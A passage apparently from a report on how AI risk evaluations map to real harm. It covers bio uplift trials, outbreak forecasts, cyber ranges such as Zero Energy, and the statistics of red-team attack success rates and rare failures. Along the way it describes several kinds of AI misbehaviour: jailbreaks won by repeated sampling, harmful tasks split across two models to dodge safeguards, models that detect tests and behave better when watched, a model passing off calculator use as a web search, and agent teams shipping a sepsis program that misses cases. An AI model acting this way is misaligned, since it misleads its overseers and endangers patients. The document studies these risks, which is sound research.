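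Many readers concluded that the main barrier was tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks and suggests that tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. It examined the task of assembling DNA, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right, of whom 12 went on to complete the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked.

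If 56 people had a sound plan and 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on work was 21%. If only 29 had a sound plan, the rate was 41%, and bad planning was a larger obstacle than it had seemed. Models often gave wrong advice at the planning step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had given all of them a sound plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at the laboratory work.

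High scores are therefore weak evidence of high risk, but how long that remains true depends on why novices fail. The next model could fix the problem if they fail because the current one gave them a bad plan, but better text will not help them much if their hands are unsteady.

### What a null result leaves open

The trial's failure to find significant uplift doesn't show that the models pose no risk, which would be the opposite misreading. The trial could have missed a real effect. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that it had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect of a given size if there is one. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

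The trial is better evidence against very large effects. If AI had raised the success rate to 40%, as the designers had assumed, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. An effect that large is very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions.

A trial of this size also can't reliably detect rare successes. Suppose AI enables one novice in 500 to do something that no novice could do without it. A group of 77 has only a 14% chance of including such a person, but if 5,000 people tried, about ten would succeed. Most trials compare averages, but the risk of a catastrophe could depend on a few unusually able and persistent people.

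Those people may not be novices, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each is much more likely to succeed. In the risk model, 10 trained actors who each have a 1% chance of success contribute as much as 1,000 novices who each have a 0.01% chance. Their uplift could also differ, because trained people are better at spotting bad advice but may need less help.

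The trial's conditions differed from those of a real attempt, so its result could be biased in either direction. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one complete project. A real actor would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, all without attracting attention. But a real actor could also spend longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and practice using the models. The models in the trial are also out of date. Even during the trial, participants gained access to newer ones, such as GPT-5 in August 2025.

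In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the nonprofit SecureBio, warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, arguing that the simplest kinds require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, a task that people had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few participants in either group finished the whole sequence of tasks.

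### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run biology trials, usually with trained people and tasks on paper. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 by asking biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet.

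None of these protocols would have worked, since even the best had two critical failures. The newer model therefore scored better without changing the outcome, but a score like this may not show how close a change is. If the failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 6.6 out of 18 would mean that 0.03% of protocols had no critical failures. That share would be 0.7% at an average of 4.3, and 15% at 1.8, the level that Anthropic had said it would consider notable. Real failures are not independent, and a protocol without critical failures still has to work in a laboratory. But the calculation shows how a steady decline in errors could lead to a sudden rise in working protocols.

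The same report illustrates why benchmark scores can't replace such trials. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos Preview scored 57%, while experts scored 22%. Yet people using it couldn't produce a complete protocol in 16 hours. In a separate exercise, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders judged that no plan was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed.

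Anthropic used teams to test the stronger Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Five groups of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned a catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. The most worrying evidence came from a beneficial task, protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three generalists and three specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert. Two of the generalists' teams outperformed all three specialists' teams. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

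Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might let generalists substitute for world-leading specialists. The evidence is weak, because there were only six teams and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory. All the teams also had the model, so one has to assume that the specialists would have won without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

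Anthropic uses two thresholds for these risks. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed the lower threshold because it can't confidently rule this out. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's poor strategic judgment, lack of new ideas, and mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch.

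An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but criticizes the evidence for it. The reviewers estimate that the conclusion depends mostly on ratings from a group of experts that may have numbered fewer than ten. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

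OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, published in November, has similar gaps. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out alone. The simulation can test planning and recovery from mistakes, but not the handling of physical equipment. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. It also invited two leading pandemic scientists to see whether the model would suggest new threats to someone who asked only open-ended questions, and they found it weak at this.

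These trials include the trained people and newer models that the novice trial left out, but most end with a written plan. Nobody has shown publicly how much a 2026 model helps a trained biologist in a real laboratory. Combining these trials with the novice trial can't provide that estimate, because the gain in planning was among experts, the gain in laboratory work was among beginners, and no single group had both.

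### Turning trial results into outbreak forecasts

Since no experiment can supply the missing quantities in the risk model, researchers have asked forecasters to estimate the overall risk directly. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%.

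Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial and answered again. Thirty left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The success rate with AI was about a fifth of what they had expected, but their median estimate of the risk fell by only a third, to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the risk model were applied mechanically to novices, making them five times as likely to succeed would make a catastrophe caused by novices five times as likely. If novices accounted for about a third of the risk and nothing else changed, the total would then rise by a factor of about 2.3 (⅔ + ⅓ × 5), which is close to the increase in the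 forecast. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for instance by assuming that the gain would shrink outside the trial. But the total also includes the risk from accidents and trained actors, so there is no reason to expect it to rise in proportion to novices' success.

These numbers are informed guesses. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The trial's confidence interval covers about an 11-fold range, so even a perfectly precise trial would have left most of the disagreement unresolved. The forecasts moved considerably closer together in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and people can converge without becoming more accurate. Predicting the trial well is only modest evidence that someone can predict outbreaks. If no outbreak happens in 2028, that will hardly help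 distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 0.03% chance.

The forecasters expected slow progress in the laboratory. They predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The reanalysis of the participants' conversations suggests these figures may be too low, because the models have already stopped making several of the mistakes that held people back. Repeating the trial would test this better than another benchmark would.

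### Precaution while the later links are unknown

The case for acting before anyone knows the full chain rests on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills a million people from 0.3% to 0.7%. Such an outbreak is still unlikely in any given year, but expected deaths rise by 4,000 a year. Safeguards that prevented even a quarter of that increase would save an expected 1,000 lives a year.

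The time needed to build safeguards strengthens the case. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, points out that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show an urgent need will not have them ready. The author accepts that a company could run a somewhat higher risk for a few months if it can tighten a model's safeguards later. A company loses that option once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it), because anyone can then keep a copy.

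Precaution also has drawbacks. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones, and a model that can help generalists protect crops from disease could be valuable to many scientists. An argument based only on the possibility of a catastrophe could justify almost any restriction, because no trial will ever show that the risk is zero. As a compromise, Anthropic restricted advanced biology in the general-use version of Mythos 5 and planned to give vetted researchers access to the full abilities.

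Companies could make such decisions easier to check by stating in advance which results would lead them to strengthen or relax their safeguards. The novice trial helps because it measured how often beginners succeed without AI, a rate experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds that AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, people will at least know that the starting point was about 7%, not 30%.

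## From cyber tests to real-world damage

Criminals and spies attack computers every day, so people can check forecasts about AI and cyberattacks sooner than forecasts about pandemics. The risk model for biology, which multiplies the number of attackers by the chance of passing each stage, also applies to cyberattacks. But cyberattacks differ in ways that most cyber tests leave out. Many attackers want money, they can choose among thousands of victims, and their victims can use the same AI to defend themselves.

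### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The simplest tests are isolated puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses them to estimate time horizons, as METR does with software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a February estimate that the leading models' 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May the test had become too easy for the newest models. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

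Other tests use real software with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none at the top level. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% at each of the first three levels. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

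The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version completed it in six of ten by May. The network was small and undefended, and the model started inside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's suitably narrow conclusion that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems once someone had gained access to the network.

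### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a research company with much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Models received only a goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

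The result supports AISI's claim that these models can break into a fairly secure network without human help, by routes its designers did not plan. That is a big advance since April. The result doesn't show that they would succeed against a well-run company. Zorz notes that the range had automated protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Because AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, the result also doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them.

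Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that real companies accumulate. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A model that fails on a hardened range could still break into a company with poor security.

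Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to Zero Energy with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This seems like a good reason to prepare, but nobody can work out from Zero Energy how many more attacks there will be or how much damage they will do.

### Defenders, targets and profit

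Defenders make a large difference. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA described simulated attacks by its own staff on two organizations. The staff gained deep access to both, but only one organization detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) identifies that organization as a water facility. The other, a government organization, failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy was more like the government organization, because it had nobody to respond to an intrusion.

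In a test, a model that fails can usually start again, but real defenders may also notice the failure and lock the attacker out. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts. If nobody notices the failures, it has a 66% chance of getting in within three attempts. If defenders notice half of the failures and respond by locking the attacker out for good, the chance falls to 44%.

An attacker doesn't have to break into any particular network. A method that works on 1% of organizations would look like a failure on a single cyber range, but someone who tried it on 5,000 organizations would get into about 50 of them.

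An attacker who wants money also has to make a profit. Attacking is worthwhile if

pV > C + qF

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success brings in, C is the cost of an attempt, q is the chance of being caught and F is the cost of being caught. A cyber test provides evidence about p and sometimes C, under laboratory conditions. It provides none about V or F.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind concentrate on C in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that AI's main danger in this area is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. Complex attacks have mostly been the work of well-funded groups because some stages take months of expert time. The researchers therefore divide an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final aim, and ask where AI would save the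 most.

The researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. They used records of past incidents and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that hold attackers back, then picked tests of the skills those stages require. They propose tracking the cost of typical attacks over time, much as a price index tracks a basket of groceries.

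It matters which stage becomes cheaper, because the criminal has to pay for all of them. Suppose a criminal spends $1,000 on choosing a target, $6,000 on getting in and $3,000 on turning the access into money. If the attack brings in $8,000 on average, it loses $2,000. A 90% saving on choosing targets lowers the total cost to $9,100, which is still more than the attack brings in. The same saving on getting in lowers the total to $4,600, and the attack becomes profitable. If the criminal counts the risk of arrest as a further $4,000 cost, the attack is unprofitable again.

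A 90% saving in a test could therefore lead to no extra attacks. It could also lead to a great many, because victims worth between $4,600 and $10,000 would all become worth attacking at about the same time.

The framework's first results, for the now obsolete Gemini 2.0 Flash, suggested that testers were focusing on the wrong skills. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges. Its success rate was only about 6% at exploiting flaws, the skill that gets most of the attention, but 40% at tasks such as avoiding detection. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues concede that estimates of attackers' costs are subjective. They mapped where AI might save attackers money, but didn't estimate how many more attacks would follow.

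### Harm beyond what was already possible

Criminals were breaking into networks long before they had AI, so the total damage from attacks that involve AI overstates AI's effect. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow, given existing defenses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea to judge AI models that anyone can download. It judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use AI too, and the marginal risk from fake intimate images of real people to be substantial. Marginal risk is still the right thing to assess, but the judgment about software flaws concerned far weaker models than today's.

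On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses involved were new and the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. However, the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Marginal risk can be high even without new abilities, since ten times as many ordinary break-ins could do roughly ten times as much damage.

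But AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total number of attacks rising. If there are 1,000 attacks a month and the number involving AI goes from 100 to 400, the total could rise to 1,300, or it could stay at 1,000 because attackers used AI in 300 attacks they would have carried out anyway. To tell which happened, researchers need to count all attacks and, ideally, measure the damage they did.

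The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. If each new model adds only 10% to expected damage over the previous one, every release looks acceptable, but after ten releases expected damage is 2.6 times as high as before the first. Comparing expected damage with its level at a fixed earlier date, as well as with its level under the previous model, would reveal the cumulative increase.

### The race to fix flaws

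As with general-equilibrium effects in the job market, a test of one user can't show what happens when attackers and software makers can both use AI to find flaws. If attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day, users are exposed from when an attack is ready until they install a fix.

| | Attack ready after | Fix installed after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 days | 60 days | 20 days |
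| Both sides twice as fast | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Only attackers twice as fast | 20 days | 60 days | 40 days |
| Only defenders twice as fast | 40 days | 30 days | none |

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, users are exposed for less time than before. Defenders may not get an equal speedup, however, because they have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it. They also have to avoid accidents that attackers can mostly ignore, since a defender's AI agent that wrongly shuts down a payroll system does the same damage an attacker might. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

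In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing began giving selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before attackers had similar models. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Progress, once limited by how fast people could find flaws, now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them.

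The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that Anthropic had by then disclosed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 97, or 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The Alliance also describes the 97 fixes as less than 1% of everything found, which is misleading because the 10,000 flaws include those that partners found, while the 97 covers only fixes to the findings Anthropic disclosed to open-source projects. The 6% is fairer, but it dates from less than two months into the project.

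In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its claims. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found many discrepancies in the project's public records but still judged AI very useful for finding flaws. Even an accurate count of flaws found is a task-level result, and it is weak evidence about safety until people have installed the fixes.

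Defenders can benefit quickly when they control the system. AISI had several models search its own cloud computing platform for security flaws, and one found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The search cost under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

So far, the most visible change has been a rise in repairs to software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than 1,000 flaws in a single month. By early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, but the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The rise in AI-assisted attacks reported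 three weeks later fits that warning, but it involved old weaknesses, so newly found flaws don't seem to have caused it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested these expectations. Security researchers reported the flaws in October 2026 after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). The flaws could let an attacker run harmful code on a server without logging in. News of them leaked before a fix was ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were patched.

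*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known exploitation attempt to October 17, four days before PHP released its emergency fixes, and describes "mass activity" soon after the release. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's report that MadPot, its network of decoy servers, detected the October 17 attempt.

But attempted attacks do not show that real systems were breached. Around October 26, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no actual breaches. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* drew the same distinction.

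Later coverage is less consistent. On November 4, Ferreira (2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers in the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which would be an odd question if attackers had taken over a large share of the world's websites.

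In this case, AI-discovered flaws did not lead straight to mass break-ins, at least through late October. This was partly luck, and the next flaw may be easier to exploit. Sanabria points out that these flaws were very hard to exploit, that the public attack programs didn't seem to work, and that two security firms with working versions kept them private.

The lack of mass attacks also doesn't prove that the warnings were exaggerated, because the warnings changed what people did. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. This response disrupted service and took up staff time, which a count of break-ins would not include.

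It is also unclear how much of the danger came from AI. Ferreira reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Without the AI-assisted audits, it might have stayed unfixed until a criminal or a spy agency found it. AI may therefore have made PHP websites safer in the long run, even if it put them in more danger for a few days in October.

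## From testing one model to the safety of a deployed system

The damage from a cyberattack depends on the defenders and the network as well as on the attacker's AI. The safety of an ordinary AI product likewise depends on more than its model. A company that releases a chatbot adds filters, monitoring, other software and human staff, and a test of the model alone leaves these out. The product can therefore be safer or more dangerous than the model's test results indicate.

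### Safety as a property of whole systems

In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several cancer patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, partly because of software errors. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, used some of the same software without hurting anyone, because separate hardware prevented overdoses. Nobody could have identified the dangerous machine by examining only the shared software.

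Aerospace engineers developed an approach called system safety in the 1950s while building American ballistic missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the approach's best-known advocates, distinguishes safety from reliability in *Safety-III* (2026). A gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Leveson also told the engineering magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly happen without any part failing, because of how the parts interact.

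In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply this idea to the misuse of AI. A phishing email may contain only a request to click on a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless for marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners can block malicious links, and companies can look for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests from one account, which is easier than judging each request separately.

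They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful.

O'Keefe's position seems more reasonable, especially now that many models work as agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords is much more likely to recognize the attack than a model that only writes the email. Safeguards in the model also matter more when people can download it, because they can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. But attackers can still hide the purpose of a task by splitting it up. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt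 showed in 2025 that people can combine two individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither does reliably alone.

### What an attack success rate counts

Red teams often summarize their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, this rate is in practice the share of harmful goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. They also note that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

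In one comparison they criticize, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. But the new method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one had to succeed with a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

To see how much repetition could achieve by itself, Chouldechova and colleagues gave an old model, Llama 2 7B, 160 requests from an earlier study without disguising them, and collected 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different system for judging responses.

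The judges, which are often AI models themselves, can also distort a comparison. Suppose two models each give a harmful response half of the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge's errors are mostly missed harmful responses for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, the measured rates of harmful responses could be 46% and 60%, even though the models are equally safe.

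Some of the requests labelled harmful in these tests are harmless. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activities, a category in which the earlier study had reported success rates above 80%. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were clearly allowed.

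Even a valid success rate may not apply to the finished product, because a service can limit an attacker's attempts by suspending accounts, just as network defenders can lock out an intruder. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If the service suspends the account after three attempts, that chance falls to about 3%, unless the attacker can open more accounts.

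Testing a prompt too few times can also give a false result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict on a single response from the small model Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on 20 responses to the same prompt. The two verdicts differed for about 7.5% of prompts.

### Rare failures at scale

If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

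1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use is 63% likely to happen at least once in a million uses, and almost certain to happen in ten million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that at the scale of today's models, a one-in-a-million behavior may occur thousands of times a day.

Testers usually run far too few tests to detect such failures. If they see no failures in n independent tests, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, though the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

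Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures. The two smaller sizes in the table match real tests. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight tests Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
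|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Existing tests are therefore good at ruling out common failures. A perfect score on 520 prompts is strong evidence that a model fails less than once in a hundred uses, but almost no evidence about failures that happen once in 100,000 uses.

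Real tests provide less information than the table suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on the same request. If 1,000 prompts consist of 40 groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 290 independent prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score then rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice, in which case a perfect score places no limit on the failure rate in real use.

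Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence per attempt. If a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time, a failed attempt reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a model fails once in 1,000 uses or half as often. But developers can calculate how much a failed attempt should change the odds only if they know how often the team breaks models of each kind, and they almost never report those rates.

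### Forecasting failures before release

Researchers can also estimate how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability, however small, that each query produces a harmful response. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

The prediction relies on a pattern in these probabilities. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability moves closer to zero by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query among 100 produces harm 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest among 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, so each tenfold increase multiplies the logarithm by about 0.75. Two more increases give −3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce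 harm about 2% of the time. A tester who collected one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harm.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, they drew both sets from the same source. The forecasts could be badly wrong if attackers change their approach or customers find new uses for a model.

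Other methods make failures more common in a test and then correct for the increase. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that provoking severe failures can be dangerous. It instead describes a way to train agents so that small tests better predict their worst failures.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehavior against what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new model write the next response in real conversations with an older model. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across several releases. When the frequency of a misbehavior changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

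With this method, models rarely seem to detect that they are being tested. This is an advantage because models that detect a test may behave better than they would with real users. An AI detector labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and its rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was wrong mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real service closely enough. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can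 easily miss catastrophic failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Copies that fail together

The formula for rare failures assumes that they are independent, but copies of a model can fail together, as in the example of ten hospitals using the same triage software. The copies have the same weights, so a prompt that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Suppose failures average one per million uses but come in batches of 1,000, because people share prompts that work. The chance of any failure in a million uses drops from 63% to about 0.1%, but each batch brings 1,000 failures. A company that could handle one failure at a time might be unable to handle a thousand in an afternoon.

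Using several copies of a model to check each other may not help much either. If one copy overlooks a mistake when it writes a program, another may overlook the same mistake when it reviews the program.

### Safe agents in a less safe team

Agents can also behave differently in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating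 the 27 needed to reach 95% would have brought the average cost to $1,445.

Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Neither a test of a single agent nor the gap on one task would have predicted how a team would do on the other task.

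Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The same behaviors explained the gap in the news task less well.

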